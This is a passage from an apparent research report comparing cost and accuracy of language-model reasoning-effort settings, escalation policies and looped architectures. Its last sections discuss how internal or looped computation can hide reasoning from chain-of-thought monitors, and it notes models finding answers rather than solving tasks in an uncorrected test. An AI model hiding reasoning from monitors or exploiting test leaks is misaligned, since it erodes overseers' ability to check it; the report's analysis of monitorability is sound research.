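| GPT-5.6-luna | 38.6% | 84.1% | 47.7% | 56.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.5% | 79.5% | 56.8% | 50.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 65.9% | 70.5% | 54.5% | 43.2% |
| Inkling | 18.2% | 65.9% | 25.0% | 54.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 65.9% | 93.2% | 54.5% | 70.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 59.1% | 84.1% | 54.5% | 72.7% |

Raising the effort added an average of 26 points across the eight models in the original environment but only 8 in the corrected one. Most of the apparent benefit on this test therefore probably came from finding the answer rather than working it out. The figures for single models are rough, since each model ran the 44 tasks only once and one task is worth 2.3 points.

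### Starting low and escalating after a failure

If nobody knows in advance which tasks need high effort, a user can start with low effort and pay for more only when the first attempt fails a check. Let c be the average cost at low effort, C the average cost at high effort, and p the share of tasks that low effort solves. If hard and easy tasks cost about the same to attempt, then

average cost of escalating = c + (1 − p) × C

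Trying low effort first and escalating only the failures saves money when p, the share of tasks that low effort solves, is greater than c/C, the low-effort price divided by the higher-effort price. At GPT-5.6-sol's SWE-Bench Pro prices of $0.27 and $1.24, low effort would have to solve more than 22% of the tasks. In practice the threshold would be higher, because tasks that fail at low effort tend to be expensive to retry.

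The researchers calculated the results of this policy from existing runs. The median savings compared with always using the highest effort were 25.3% on the AIME, 41.5% on GPQA and 15.5% on the corrected SWE-Bench Pro. On Terminal-Bench, all eight models solved more tasks. GPT-5.6-sol rose from 83.0% to 88.6% while its cost fell by 17.4%, and Kimi K3 rose from 73.0% to 84.3% while its cost fell by 30.5%.

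Four models cost more under this policy on Terminal-Bench, with increases from 8.2% for GPT-5.6-luna to 88.3% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The retries can't have cost more than running every task at the highest effort, so DeepSeek-V4-Flash's low-effort runs must have cost at least 88% as much as its "max" runs. Its low setting therefore saved little.

Escalating never solved fewer tasks than the highest effort alone, but that follows from the method, which counts a task as solved if either attempt succeeded. The researchers made a fairer comparison with the DeepSWE runs by giving every policy a second attempt if the first one failed. The table shows the share of tasks solved and the average cost per task.

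| Model | Low, then low | Low, then highest | Highest, then highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 2.8%, $0.03 | 57.1%, $0.31 | 70.6%, $0.43 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 34.7%, $0.61 | 64.6%, $1.69 | 72.0%, $2.38 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59.6%, $1.69 | 76.8%, $3.80 | 79.9%, $6.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.8%, $3.81 | 59.0%, $10.99 | 64.2%, $17.61 |
| GLM-5.2 ("high" as low) | 52.7%, $4.78 | 57.5%, $5.50 | 61.5%, $6.14 |

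With two attempts allowed, every model solved the most tasks at high effort. Escalating was a compromise. It was a good one for GPT-5.6-sol, because using high effort instead would have added 3.1 points but raised the cost by 59%.

The policy needs a reliable external check, such as a set of tests, and many real tasks don't have one. Letting the model choose its own effort from the task description avoids this need, but it did not consistently work better than choosing at random. This fits the earlier finding that models' estimates of difficulty depend partly on superficial features of a question.

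### The earlier concern about thinking instead of acting

When reasoning models were new, researchers worried that agents would reason when they should act. *The Danger of Overthinking* (Cuadron, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses "overthinking" to mean relying too much on internal reasoning and failing to get feedback from the environment. It describes agents that kept planning without carrying out their plans, agents that sent a series of dependent commands without waiting for the first result, and agents that gave up or declared success based on a prediction.

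Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 4,018 runs by 19 models from 0 to 10 for this behavior, without being told whether the runs had succeeded. Models with higher scores solved fewer problems, and reasoning models scored nearly three times as high as other models. The models also differed in size, training and ability to use tools, so this correlation doesn't show how much of the failure came from too much reasoning.

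The study also compared two effort settings of OpenAI's o1. At high effort, o1 solved 29.1% of the problems for $1,400, and at low effort it solved 21.0% for $400. Running it twice at low effort and keeping the run with the lower overthinking score solved 27.3% for $800. Unlike escalation, this method didn't require testing the result. But the $800 covers only the two runs, not the cost of having another model read and score them.

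The models tested in 2026 don't fit the earlier description well. GPT-5.6-sol made almost twice as many calls on SWE-Bench Pro tasks at its highest effort as at "low", so more reasoning came with more action. For such a model, the main drawback of high effort may be a long run with many tests and searches, rather than a long delay before the first command.

### Computation without written tokens

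A model can also do more computation without writing more. In an ordinary language model, each token passes once through a fixed stack of layers. The model has to write a token before it can use a finished result as the starting point for another full pass, so long calculations usually need a long trace. A looped model sends its intermediate results through some of the same layers several times before it writes the next token.

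*Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model...* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI used this looping technique in part of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI researchers responded that they had limited the looping so that people could still follow the model's written reasoning. Kahn also cites studies in which looped models matched ordinary ones while using 50 to 90% less computing power.

A token count doesn't measure those savings correctly. Suppose an ordinary model has 60 layers and solves a problem in 1,000 tokens, which takes 60,000 layer passes. A looped version runs 20 of its 60 layers three times, so each token takes 100 passes. If it solves the same problem in 600 tokens, it also uses 60,000 passes. A length penalty would fall by 40% even though the computation hadn't changed. If a model could choose how often to loop and the reward penalized only tokens, training would favor extra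 loops over extra tokens.

The same problem arises without loops when developers compare models of different sizes. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) points out that larger models do more computation per token, which leaves more room for reasoning that never appears in the text. Improvements in pretraining have a similar effect. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that these improvements have made models much smarter even without written reasoning. A short trace from such a model may mean that it needed fewer steps or did more of them internally.

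A model can still write its working in the answer when reasoning is turned off, so turning it off doesn't settle which explanation is right. This may be why Claude Sonnet 5 scored 79.7% on the 2026 AIME with reasoning off and 72.3% at "low" effort in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* A penalty that counts only reasoning tokens, like the one in DeepSeek's effort formula, would miss working that had moved into the answer. Kim and colleagues penalized everything the agent wrote, which would include that working, but their penalty left out the tokens the agent read and the computation behind each token.

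Shortening a trace can also make a model harder to supervise, since OpenAI found that longer written reasoning is easier to monitor.
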